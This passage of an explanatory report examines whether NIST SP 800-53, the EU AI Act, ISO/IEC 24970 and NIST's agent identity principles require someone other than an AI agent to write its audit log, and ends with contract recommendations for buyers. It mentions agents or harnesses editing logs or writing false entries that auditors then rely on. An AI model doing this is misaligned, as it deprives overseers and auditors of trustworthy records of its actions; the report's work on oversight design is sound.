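Two controls in NIST's security catalogue, SP 800-53, come fairly close to requiring this separation. AC-5, on separation of duties, requires an organisation to identify which duties of individuals need separating and to set access permissions to match. NIST's discussion gives the example that staff who administer access shouldn't also administer audit functions. But the organisation chooses the duties, and the control refers to individuals, so an operator has to decide for itself to include agents. AU-9 requires protection of logs and logging tools against unauthorised access, change and deletion, with an alert when any of these happens. But if the company has given its agent permission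 to edit the log, the edit is authorised and AU-9 doesn't rule it out. Stricter versions of AU-9 put logs on a separate system, limit which privileged users manage logging, or require two people to approve a deletion, but none requires someone other than the actor to write the entry.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers (the organisations that use the systems), respectively, to keep those logs that are under their control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise. A file that the harness writes could satisfy the wording of all three articles. *Auditable Claims* also criticises Article 12 for not specifying which records would settle a claim or who writes them.

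These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amendment in July postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, had reached its final draft by September 2026. *Auditable Claims* was written without access to the text, so a supplier's promise to follow the standard is not yet evidence that an independent identity writes the log.

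NIST's newest work comes closest to the principle. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper that, according to Biometric Update's *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity, authorization standards to agentic*, asked for comments on topics including auditing and set no requirements. On 27 October NIST published ten design principles in a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them as treating each agent as a separate identity and recording its actions in a tamper-evident trail that it can't alter. As summarised, the principles forbid the agent to edit old entries but don't specify who must write new ones, so a harness could still write a false entry into a trail that nobody can change afterwards. NIST acknowledges that current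 standards and technology don't fully meet every principle, and it plans a practice guide.

| Rule | What it demands | Independent writer? | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SP 800-53, AC-5 | Separation of the duties that the organisation identifies | Only if the organisation lists acting and recording | Applies to many US federal systems; voluntary for most others |
| SP 800-53, AU-9 | Protection of logs and logging tools | No | The same |
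| AI Act, Article 12 | The technical ability to log events | No | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Keeping those logs for at least six months | No | The same |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging for AI systems | Not established | Final draft in September 2026 |
| NIST's agent identity principles | A trail that the agent can't alter | Not stated in the summary | Guidance only |

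A certificate can create the same confusion. Kuan points out that SOC 2, the audit Bashi AI was preparing for, requires an independent auditor. But that auditor may still be reading records the agent wrote.

*Auditable Claims* recommends that standards bodies require a named second writer for every class of consequential action, and regular reconciliation of the two records. Until they do, a buyer can put the same terms in its contract. The supplier would name the identity that writes each record, let the buyer's auditor fetch the independent record directly from its source, and report any change to recording within a set number of days.
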